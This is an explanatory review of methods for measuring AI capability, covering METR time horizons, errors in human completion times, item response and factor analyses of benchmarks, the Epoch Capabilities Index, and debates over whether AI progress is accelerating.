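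Moss found much larger gaps in METR's data. METR quoted the approximate figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in its reply but was not certain they referred to that model.

| 80% horizon | Moss, typical tasks | METR | Moss, random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 minutes | 42 minutes | 5 minutes |

Moss argued that success on randomly chosen tasks is what matters in practice, but that METR's figures roughly described success on typical tasks. If so, METR's 80% horizons would be about ten times too long.

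METR replied that its method comes closer to measuring success on random tasks, since it fits one curve to both easy and hard tasks. The spread in difficulty flattens that curve. In the example, a single curve through the last column has a slope of about 0.87 instead of 1.5, and it gives the correct 80% horizon for random tasks without separate averaging. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figures describe typical tasks, but also doubted that they describe random ones.

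Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, reported a different result from a similar model in the discussion of Moss's post. Barry's model also defined success by random tasks, but its 80% horizons for recent frontier models were about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason is that Barry separated researchers' guesses of human times from measured times, while Moss treated them alike, so errors in the guesses counted as differences in difficulty. Moss agreed that this could explain Moss's shorter horizons.

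Nguyen and Fithian's work also supports METR's reply. Their second version averages explicitly over the spread between tasks, as Moss recommends. For the strongest models, its success curves are almost the same as those of the straight-line method, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error.

Still, an 80% horizon is a weaker measurement than a 50% one. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explained that a two-parameter curve cannot fit an agent's high and low success rates independently. An agent that succeeds on 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of 8-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If it improves to 35% on the 8-hour tasks and stays the same on the others, its 50% horizon grows to just over three hours, but its 80% horizon falls to 23 minutes, even though the agent has not become worse at any of the tasks.

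The choice between typical and random tasks affects forecasts less than it affects the horizons themselves. If growth stays exponential, Moss expects AI to reach an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones. If growth accelerates along a quadratic curve, the dates are February 2028 and January 2029. Four growth curves, including one that eventually levels off, fit past results about equally well, so it isn't possible to tell from the data which shape is right. Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimates that the 50% horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate. Moss's intervals are too narrow because they treat the human times as exact.

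### Errors in the human times

METR can judge how accurate its human times are by comparing testers who completed the same task, and by comparing researchers' guesses with later measurements. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of guesses within a factor of four. Averaging reduces the error. With the same scatter, the geometric mean of four attempts should be within a factor of 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time. But 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, including most of the longest ones, have only a guess.

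Random errors of this kind mix easy tasks with hard ones at each recorded length, which flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. They also tend to lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. Success on those tasks makes an agent look more capable than it is.

METR can't remove the errors, so it estimated their effect by adding more. It made 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the horizons and extended the trend back to zero noise. This shortened Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. The correction also reduced the difference between the standard curve and the version with one slope for all models from more than three and a half hours to 13 minutes.

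However, the result is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. METR can't rule out any correction between zero and 60%. A simpler test, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, shortened recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

In a reanalysis on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how uncertainty in human times affects the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would lengthen or shorten all horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that large is realistic, since METR's own estimate of the spread between testers corresponds to a factor of about 2.2.

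The trend in time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves, because an error that scales every horizon equally doesn't change how often they double. If METR's testers took 2.3 times as long as typical professionals on every task, for example, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. Even an error that affects only the newest models has a limited effect on a long trend. METR's correction for Opus 4.6 removes about two thirds of a doubling, out of nearly eight doublings since the first GPT-4.

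An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Suppose the testers who completed 8-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who completed 30-minute tasks. The slower testers would have needed 16 hours for the long tasks, so the two task lengths are really five doublings apart instead of four. If the best agents took 16 months to progress from the short tasks to the long ones, their horizon doubled every 3.2 months instead of every four. ErnestScribbler thinks this bias is possible, because harder tasks may have had stronger testers, but could not test for it and has asked METR for the data.

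### Predicting human time from AI results

If human time and difficulty for AI are closely related, it should be possible to predict one from the other in either direction. *BRIDGE*, by a team including researchers at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, goes from AI results to human time. The data cover METR's 170 TH1 tasks and four other benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified, with 500 real software bugs
- 38 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, each counted as three tasks: a valid entry, an above-average result and a medal
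- GDPval, with professional work from 44 occupations
- the hacking suite Cybench

Only 51% of the combinations of model and task had a result. An item response model estimated a difficulty and a slope for every task from these results. The researchers related difficulty to the logarithm of human time by fitting a straight line to METR's tasks, the only ones with detailed human times. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a typical one-hour task should take a person about eleven and a half hours.

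The line explains 81% of the variation in log human time across METR's tasks, which range from one second to 30 hours. If task lengths were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, an R² of 0.81 would still leave a typical error of about a factor of four, similar to the spread Moss found. An error of that size means the method is better at distinguishing minutes from hours than one hour from three.

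The researchers checked the predictions on two benchmarks whose human times they had not used to fit the line. Annotators had sorted the SWE-bench Verified bugs into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the median prediction rose from each band to the next. The predictions matched the bands better than predictions from two simpler methods did. One method converted each task's success rate directly into a time, and its results were too low. The other used Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the human time from the task description, but the estimates were too close together to separate the longer bands.

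On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the recorded time, but the R² was only 0.45. Errors that small would normally give a higher R², so either the tasks had similar lengths or the few misses were large. The recorded times are from the fastest team in each hacking contest, while the line is based on times from professionals who were new to METR's tasks, so an accurate method should have predicted longer times. The close match may mean that hacking tasks are easier for AI models than software tasks of the same length.

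The method can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no model has solved, because the results put no upper limit on it. The researchers left such tasks out of their Cybench analysis, though these tasks would best show what current agents cannot do.

Results were also less clear on MLE-bench and GDPval, where success falls much more gradually as the predicted time increases, so an agent's score gives less information about the length of task it can manage. GDPval is also a problem because no program can score it, so the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

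If agents struggle with a task that people complete in seconds, *BRIDGE* predicts a long human time, and no one can detect the error from the AI results alone. The method can therefore extend METR's scale to tasks similar to METR's, but finding out which tasks are similar enough still requires some human timing.

### Work outside software

METR had already found that neither video length nor freelance pay worked as a substitute for difficulty. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., April 2026) covers a much wider range of work, using thousands of workers' evaluations of labour-market tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian's summary, it found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success. The contrast with METR's suite may come partly from the scoring, since the study used workers' judgments and METR used automatic checks.

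When human time only weakly predicts an agent's success, small improvements can change its time horizon a lot. Suppose an agent's success rate on ten-minute tasks rises from 50% to 60%. With METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, the agent's horizon grows from 10 minutes to 16. With a slope of 0.1, the same improvement raises it to nearly three hours.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest detecting this problem by comparing two models' success rates at both of their horizons. In the example with the flat slope, the older agent succeeds on 50% of ten-minute tasks and 40% of three-hour tasks, while the newer one succeeds on 60% of ten-minute tasks and 50% of three-hour tasks. Their success rates differ by only ten percentage points at either length, so the seventeenfold gap between their horizons greatly exaggerates the difference.

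Tasks can share a common scale even when human time does not predict their difficulty. An item response model can be fitted using only the agents' results, so it could rank both tasks and agents in a field where time horizons have little meaning. Researchers would have to find another property of the tasks that tracks difficulty to give such a scale an understandable unit. Nguyen and Fithian expect that this may be necessary in robotics.

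## Whether one number can describe an agent's abilities

An item response model can rank agents and tasks without human completion times, but it still describes each agent's capability with a single number. This is justified only if the scores have one main dimension. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the tasks must also be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know an agent's capability, its result on one task doesn't help predict its result on another.

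When two suites rank a pair of agents in opposite orders, as DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 do with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, a single number has to be wrong about one of the suites. In this invented example, a suite of questions and a suite of agent tasks both have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 on the ECI scale:

| | Question suite | Agent suite | Best single capability |
|---|---|---|---|
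| Model A | 80% | 40% | 154.1 |
| Model B | 60% | 55% | 153.0 |

Both suites have the same curve, so the single capability value that best fits each model is the one whose expected score equals the model's average, which is 60% for A and 57.5% for B. A ranks first, so the scale predicts that A will also do better on the agent suite, but B is 15 percentage points ahead there. Adding two more question suites with the same results would raise A to 158.5 and B to 153.5, widening A's lead from one point to five even though neither model's agent performance had changed. Epoch AI acknowledges the reverse case, in which a highly specialised model gets a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

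Multidimensional item response theory gives each agent several abilities, and gives each suite a weight for each ability:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ − difficulty)))

If the question suite depended only on the first ability and the agent suite only on the second, this formula would reproduce all four scores in the example. That proves little, because four ability values can fit any four scores. Researchers need scores from many models on many suites to find out whether the extra abilities are real.

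### Counting the dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to count dimensions. A researcher rescales each benchmark's scores to the same mean and spread, then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. The second component captures the most of what remains, and so on. Factor analysis is similar, but separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one.

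If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model with the same harness. Four of the benchmarks represent paid professional or agentic work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and two tests of conversational agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Ninety-six configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, had complete results. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of 81%, and the actual share was 79.4%.

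Researchers use parallel analysis to decide which components are more than noise. They generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components larger than nearly all their random counterparts. Zhu's first component contained as much variation as 9.5 separate benchmarks, far above the threshold of 1.8. The second contained only 0.9 benchmarks' worth, below its threshold of about 1.6, so Zhu kept one dimension. But the scores are so strongly correlated that a separate dimension for agentic work could hardly have passed this test. If the four work benchmarks correlated perfectly with one another and every other pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.79, the second component would still contain only 0.6 benchmarks' worth of variation. Zhu also removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, which weakens the correlations, and again found one dimension.

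Large gaps on particular tasks can occur even when the first component is dominant. When two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79, a model's positions on them typically differ by 0.65 standard deviations, and for about one model in eight they differ by at least one standard deviation.

These gaps matter most when the models are similar overall. If a buyer considers only models whose general capability has a quarter of the full sample's standard deviation, but whose specialities vary as much as before, the shared variance falls from 0.79 to 0.79/16, or 0.05, and the specific variance stays at 0.21. The correlation between benchmarks drops to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.21), or 0.19, and the first component's share of 12 benchmarks to about 26%. A single number can therefore distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5 on almost any task but still be a poor guide to which of this month's models is best at office work.

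Other analyses have found different numbers of dimensions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks from the same leaderboard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three moderately correlated factors, for language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Zhu cites another study that found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. These studies used different benchmarks and different rules for deciding how many factors to keep, so their counts are not directly comparable.

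### How much of the first dimension is time

Newer models are better at nearly everything, which makes benchmarks correlate even if they measure unrelated abilities. If a developer had one team improving its models' chess each year and another improving their translation, both scores would rise together. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, this shared trend inflates correlations between benchmarks that cover many years of models, including the correlation between METR's time horizons and FrontierMath.

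In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of −5 to 33 percentage points. The drop was 24 points when the data had one row per model instead of one per reasoning setting. The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods.

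Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed models from different periods separately. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Krakauer suggests that models have become more specialised. However, the later group has only four models, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically produce a share of about 64%. The smaller share is therefore very weak evidence of specialisation.

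### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the data behind the ECI, which then covered 39 benchmarks. The analysis kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across its reasoning settings. It replaced each missing score with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. These filled-in scores follow patterns already in the data, so they may make the main components look stronger than they are.

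The first component captured about half of the variation, much less than in Zhu's analysis. By the formula above, that corresponds to an average correlation of a little under 0.5. One likely reason is that Epoch AI's collection is more varied, with games, computer use and video, whereas Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had results on it.

The twelve main benchmarks all had positive weights on the first component, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and together they made up 80% of it. The twelve include some agent tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified and the game suite Balrog, but not TheAgentCompany, OSWorld or OSUniverse, which test office work and computer use.

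Those three suites dominate the second component, along with the Factorio Learning Environment, a game about building factories:

| Benchmark | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |
| VPCT (visual physics puzzles) | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics, than its general capability suggests. The five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and o4-mini. A colleague of the author called the pattern "Claude", which gave the component its name.

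In a parallel analysis, the second component was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. The models at the top of the list date from 2024 and 2025, so the second component may describe Anthropic's priorities at the time better than it describes current models. But if the component is real, the ECI somewhat underestimates Claude models of that period on agent tasks and overestimates them on hard mathematics.

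Epoch AI uses the result to compare two explanations for the first component. Under the "deep" explanation, one ability underlies very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. Under the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

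The difference matters for tasks that no benchmark covers. A model with a higher ECI should also be better at those tasks in a deep world, but in a contingent world it might not be unless its developer had worked on them. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that models have not been trained on, but notes that nobody outside the AI companies knows what would count as unusual.

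### Predicting missing scores

The main argument for a single number is that researchers can use it to predict scores they have left out. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones. Scores therefore correlate almost as strongly across categories as within them.

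A correlation of 0.68 is still too low for converting one score directly into another. Knowing the first score would reduce the uncertainty about the second by only about 20%, according to the formula Moses gives for such conversions. Combining many benchmarks gives much better predictions. Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the average of the other eleven. The predictions explained 77% of the variation, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations, about half the error from guessing the mean for every model.

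Using three factors instead of one average raised the explained variation to 81% and lowered the error to 0.43. So the scores contain some information that a single number misses, even though the parallel analysis found only one dimension. The gain was similar on the eight other benchmarks, so it wasn't specific to agentic work. It also depended on the statistical method. With decision trees, which fitted the data less well, the single average did better than the three factors. In every test, the other three work benchmarks were among the predictors, so Zhu's result does not show that question sets alone can predict agentic work.

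*PACE* (2026) proposes making that kind of prediction. It argues that a suite such as SWE-bench requires planning, code generation and verification, which cheaper question sets also test. Well-chosen questions might then replace an expensive agent run. This should work better when a task is hard because of one of those skills than when it is hard because the agent must combine them over hundreds of steps.

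Task-by-task results allow a closer look than whole-benchmark scores. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted a one-dimensional model to four suites of agentic coding tasks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. They divided an agent's capability into a part for the AI model and a part for the scaffold:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(model + scaffold − difficulty)))

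Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do, so the suites can be linked through them. Accuracy here is the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would score 0.5. For new combinations of known models and scaffolds, accuracy was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench. Predictions based only on each task's average success rate, with no information about the agent, scored 0.85 and 0.84.

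When Ge and colleagues fitted SWE-bench Pro and GSO separately, the accuracy was about 0.92 on each. When they fitted all four suites together, with one ability for each model and scaffold, it was 0.91 on both. Using one scale therefore seems to have reduced accuracy very little, although the two analyses did not use exactly the same agents. They did not test how many dimensions the data have. All four suites test programming, so these results do not show whether the same scale would fit office work or web research.

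The best accuracy was only 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO when the team had no results from the suite being predicted. Without such results, the fit had to estimate each task's difficulty from its description, tests and solution, and those estimates were rough. Knowing an agent's capability is therefore not enough to predict which tasks it will complete in a new suite.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also found that item response models often predicted results on unseen tasks much better than several strong alternatives. Its method chose informative tasks that used few tokens, which cut the tokens needed to estimate a model's abilities about tenfold.

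Even a narrow field can have more than one dimension, though. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) fitted item response models to ACPBench-Hard, a set of planning problems whose answers a program can check, and reports evidence for two distinct planning abilities. Testing for separate abilities is harder with AI models than with pupils. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) points out that there are few models and many tasks, and that the models' abilities may form clusters instead of the bell curve that classical methods assume.

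### Four axes and human baselines

A single scale works less well when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in VPCT and the original ARC-AGI, but do little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, so whether people rank above or below them depends on the test.

A Bayesian extension of the ECI from late summer 2026 deals with this by using four abilities instead of one. It uses the multidimensional formula above, with an allowance for lucky guesses. Weights cannot be negative, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The developers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. The test-takers include nine groups of people, ranging from average humans to committees of experts.

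They named each axis after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it:

| Axis | Defining benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP (biology and chemistry), FrontierMath | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | about level with a skilled generalist |
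| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older sets | unknown, because no one has run the newest models |

The science result partly reflects how broad the questions are. Chemistry PhDs averaged 43% on the chemistry part of WMDP, while the best model scored 81%. A model can outscore specialists on such a test by knowing more of the field than any one of them, without being better at research.

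The four-axis model clearly beat the single-axis model in leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts scores it was not fitted to. The difference was about 1,000 points, with an uncertainty of 33. But the comparison included human scores and puzzles that people find easy, so part of the gain must come from separating people from AI models. This result does not show that four dimensions are needed to describe AI models alone.

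The data alone also could not determine the axes. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six per test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and weights predicted those scores equally well. Repeated runs of the calculation found two different sets of axes. The developers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes. With three axes, the runs disagreed even under the same assumptions.

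Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently, mostly by putting them much lower on the agentic axis, and fitted the scores as well as the other six. The position of AI models relative to people is therefore least certain on the axis that matters most for autonomous work, because very few people have taken the agent benchmarks.

### Differences within software work

METR's suite is narrower than the ECI, but it also has surprising results. For example, GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks near its horizon. If some property of the tasks explained these failures, that property could serve as a second dimension alongside human time.

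In a 2026 analysis, a researcher looked for such properties in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore each task's environment and grade the task on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent can check its score with little effort, whether the task resembles common training tasks, and whether it requires new ideas. The researcher then took two strong models from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6), and calculated how far their success rates were above or below what their time-horizon curves predicted.

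The result was almost entirely negative. The researcher had named the three most promising properties in advance, but their effects were small, and one was in the wrong direction. In a wider set, only one property had a significant effect in the expected direction. That property was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and its effect was barely significant, on one of three measures. The researcher still believes agents have distinct strengths and weaknesses. GPT-5.4's grades may have been inaccurate, errors in the human times could hide a real pattern, and METR's tasks may be too alike, since nearly all are technical tasks that a program can score.

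A much larger difference appears between METR's suite and MirrorCode, which METR developed with Epoch AI. *MirrorCode* describes 25 programs, from Unix utilities to bioinformatics tools, that an agent has to rebuild without seeing the source code. The agent gets the original program, its documentation and example tests. To pass, its version has to produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests so that the agent cannot just store the answers.

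METR found that agents do better on MirrorCode than on TH1.1. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, although its 50% horizon on TH1.1 was 12 hours. One such success does not contradict that horizon, because the curve through Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons predicts that it should complete about a quarter of tasks that take two 40-hour weeks. Regular success on such tasks would contradict it. However, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that models reliably rebuild the small programs but none of the large ones.

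METR has suggested two explanations for the better results. MirrorCode tasks have a precise specification that an agent can check its work against, and AI companies may already train their models on similar tasks. Both are plausible, but the analysis of METR's own tasks gave little support to either as a general rule. Simpler explanations are also possible. The programs are open source, so models may have seen the original code during training, and the several weeks given for the bioinformatics toolkit is Epoch AI's estimate, not a measured time.

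The two explanations have different consequences for a common scale. If agents do better at rebuilding programs because the specifications are precise, they will have shorter horizons on projects with vague goals, however good they become at rebuilding programs. If they do better because of training, the advantage could spread to any kind of task that companies choose to train on. Testing agents on the same programs with only a loose description of what each should do would help distinguish between the explanations.

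The difference also makes it harder to extend METR's scale with longer tasks. LawrenceC, who works at METR, said in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of the existing suite's tasks, and that models had partly saturated it before it was finished. If METR had simply added MirrorCode's tasks to TH1.1, strong agents' horizons would have grown partly because the type of work had changed.

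## Whether equal steps on a scale mean equal progress

A scale can rank agents correctly without measuring how far apart they are. A correct ranking is enough to show that model A is better than model B. Claims that AI progress is steady, slowing or accelerating, or that it has doubled in speed, compare distances between scores. They therefore require an interval scale, on which a point means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another also require a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not.

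### Stretching a scale without changing its predictions

Suppose the best model gains ten points a year on an item response scale, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 115 and a slope of 0.1. Now replace every capability and difficulty x with 2^((x − 100)/10), so that each gain of ten points becomes a doubling. The predictions stay the same if the curve changes too:

expected score = 1 / (1 + (stretched difficulty / stretched capability)^1.44)

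The exponent is the old slope multiplied by 10/ln 2. A third scale, the square root of the points above 100, gives the same predictions with a suitable curve.

| Year | Original capability | Stretched | Compressed | Expected score on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 18% |
| 2 | 110 | 2 | 3.2 | 38% |
| 3 | 120 | 4 | 4.5 | 62% |
| 4 | 130 | 8 | 5.5 | 82% |

Progress is steady on the first scale, accelerates on the second and slows on the third. Benchmark results cannot show which scale is right, because all three predict the same scores. Moving a scale's zero point or changing its unit, as Epoch AI does with its two anchor models, does not affect whether progress looks steady, because it multiplies every distance by the same number.

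METR's time horizon is a stretched scale of this kind. Its formula uses the logarithm of human time, but it can be rewritten in minutes as success = 1 / (1 + (human time / horizon)^slope), which has the same form as the formula above. If a series of models rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the same series accelerates when the horizon is plotted in hours.

If the curve relating capability to score could take any rising shape on each benchmark, the scores would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. The ECI avoids this ambiguity by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. There is little evidence for this particular shape, since a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the data about as well.

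Smoothly stretching a scale can bend a straight trend gradually, but it can't put a sharp corner in it. If progress appears to speed up suddenly, either something really changed or the scale joins different task suites at that point.

### Lewis's case against the current measures

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale. In Lewis's account, a measurement depends on two links, one from the score to the trait that the test measures and one from that trait to what people care about. Rankings usually remain correct even if both links are loose, but distances remain meaningful only if both are nearly exact. For example, running speed has a proper unit and helps a footballer, but nobody would say a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better at football.

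On the first link, Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, whose distances also come from a statistical convention. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks would look much the same. But rank is a poor measure of progress because it depends on how often companies release models. If a company divided one large improvement into a hundred small releases, its final model would climb a hundred places instead of one. ECI values similarly depend on benchmark designers, who aim for a difficulty that separates current models.

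A stricter item response model could use the same slope for all benchmarks. One point of capability would then raise the log-odds of success by the same amount on every benchmark. Even then, the scale would measure how well models do on benchmark tasks, so a model with a thousand times better odds of success on coding tasks would not necessarily be a thousand times better at coding.

Three ways of comparing GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 put the models in the same order but disagree about the size of the gaps between them. Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In Ho and colleagues' capability estimates, the later step is about twice as large as the earlier one, and in hours of time horizon it is about 30 times as large.

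Measuring capability in hours also gives strange results for recent models. The 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this update added more than all earlier AI research. For 80% horizons, Lewis puts the gain at about 40% of all earlier progress. But any quantity that doubles every six months grows more in the latest seven months than in all the time before.

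### A possible shared artefact in 2024

Both the ECI and time horizons show faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures by fitting steady and accelerating curves to past results and checking which better predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

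Lewis suggests that the measures may instead share a flaw. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills these models are best at. Adding such benchmarks gives those skills more weight in the index, just as adding two question suites widened model A's lead in the earlier example. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI's fit puts on extreme values.

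METR's suite may have a similar seam between SWAA's single steps of software work and HCAST's longer tasks, which require an agent to get many steps right. If a task has ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate for the whole task from 35% to 60%. The same improvement therefore raises HCAST results much more than SWAA results. Lewis finds that progress speeds up once models have passed about a quarter of the suite, which is roughly where the tasks shift from SWAA to HCAST.

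WeirdML, the one measure in Epoch AI's study that did not accelerate, also fits this explanation. It is a single benchmark with a gentle slope, so it has no point where older tests are joined to newer ones.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Older benchmarks may have gentle fitted slopes only because most of the models tested on them score near the maximum. The formula may also handle the steeper new benchmarks without distortion. The seam in METR's suite can hardly explain all of the faster growth in horizons. The first GPT-4 already had a horizon longer than any SWAA task, yet horizons have grown faster among models released since 2024 than among all those released since 2023. However, the scale may be uneven further up, because difficulty barely rises across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes.

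### Agreement between measures and the meaning of an hour

One reply to Lewis is that the ECI and time horizons agree, and differ only in their units. Ho and colleagues give the conversion from their raw capability scale:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

By this conversion, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points on the ECI scale, so linear growth in ECI means exponential growth in the horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 3.8 months, close to METR's own estimate for models since 2023.

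Lewis accepts that the two charts show essentially the same picture. Their agreement is evidence against a large distortion in only one of them, because that would bend the relationship between the two. A small bend could go unnoticed, since the conversion leaves 15% of the variation unexplained. The agreement also can't rule out a distortion that both measures share, or settle whether points or hours are the better unit of capability.

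Another defence is that hours have meaning outside the test. They have a true zero, and employers pay for work by the hour, so an agent that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. But differences in time may exaggerate differences in ability. METR's maintainers fixed issues many times faster than its contractors, though few people would call them many times as capable. Psychological studies find that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to their ability. Steady gains in an agent's ability would then produce exponential growth in its time horizon, so that growth may reflect how human completion times rise with difficulty rather than exponential gains in AI ability.

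Usefulness has not followed the horizon closely either. Lewis notes that as horizons grew from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software developers went from showing that they were about 20% slower with AI to showing that they were about 20% faster, though the later figure has many caveats.

Lewis considers money the least bad measure, since a dollar has a clear value whatever capability turns out to be. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total rises, even if neither company's growth does.

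### Detecting an acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an index like the ECI could detect faster progress. They simulated models whose capability grew at a steady rate until a certain date and faster afterwards, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They then tried to recover the change from the simulated scores alone:

1. Estimate every model's capability from the scores.
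2. Take the models that were the best at their release and fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, letting the computer choose its date.
3. Divide the later slope by the earlier one, and report an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

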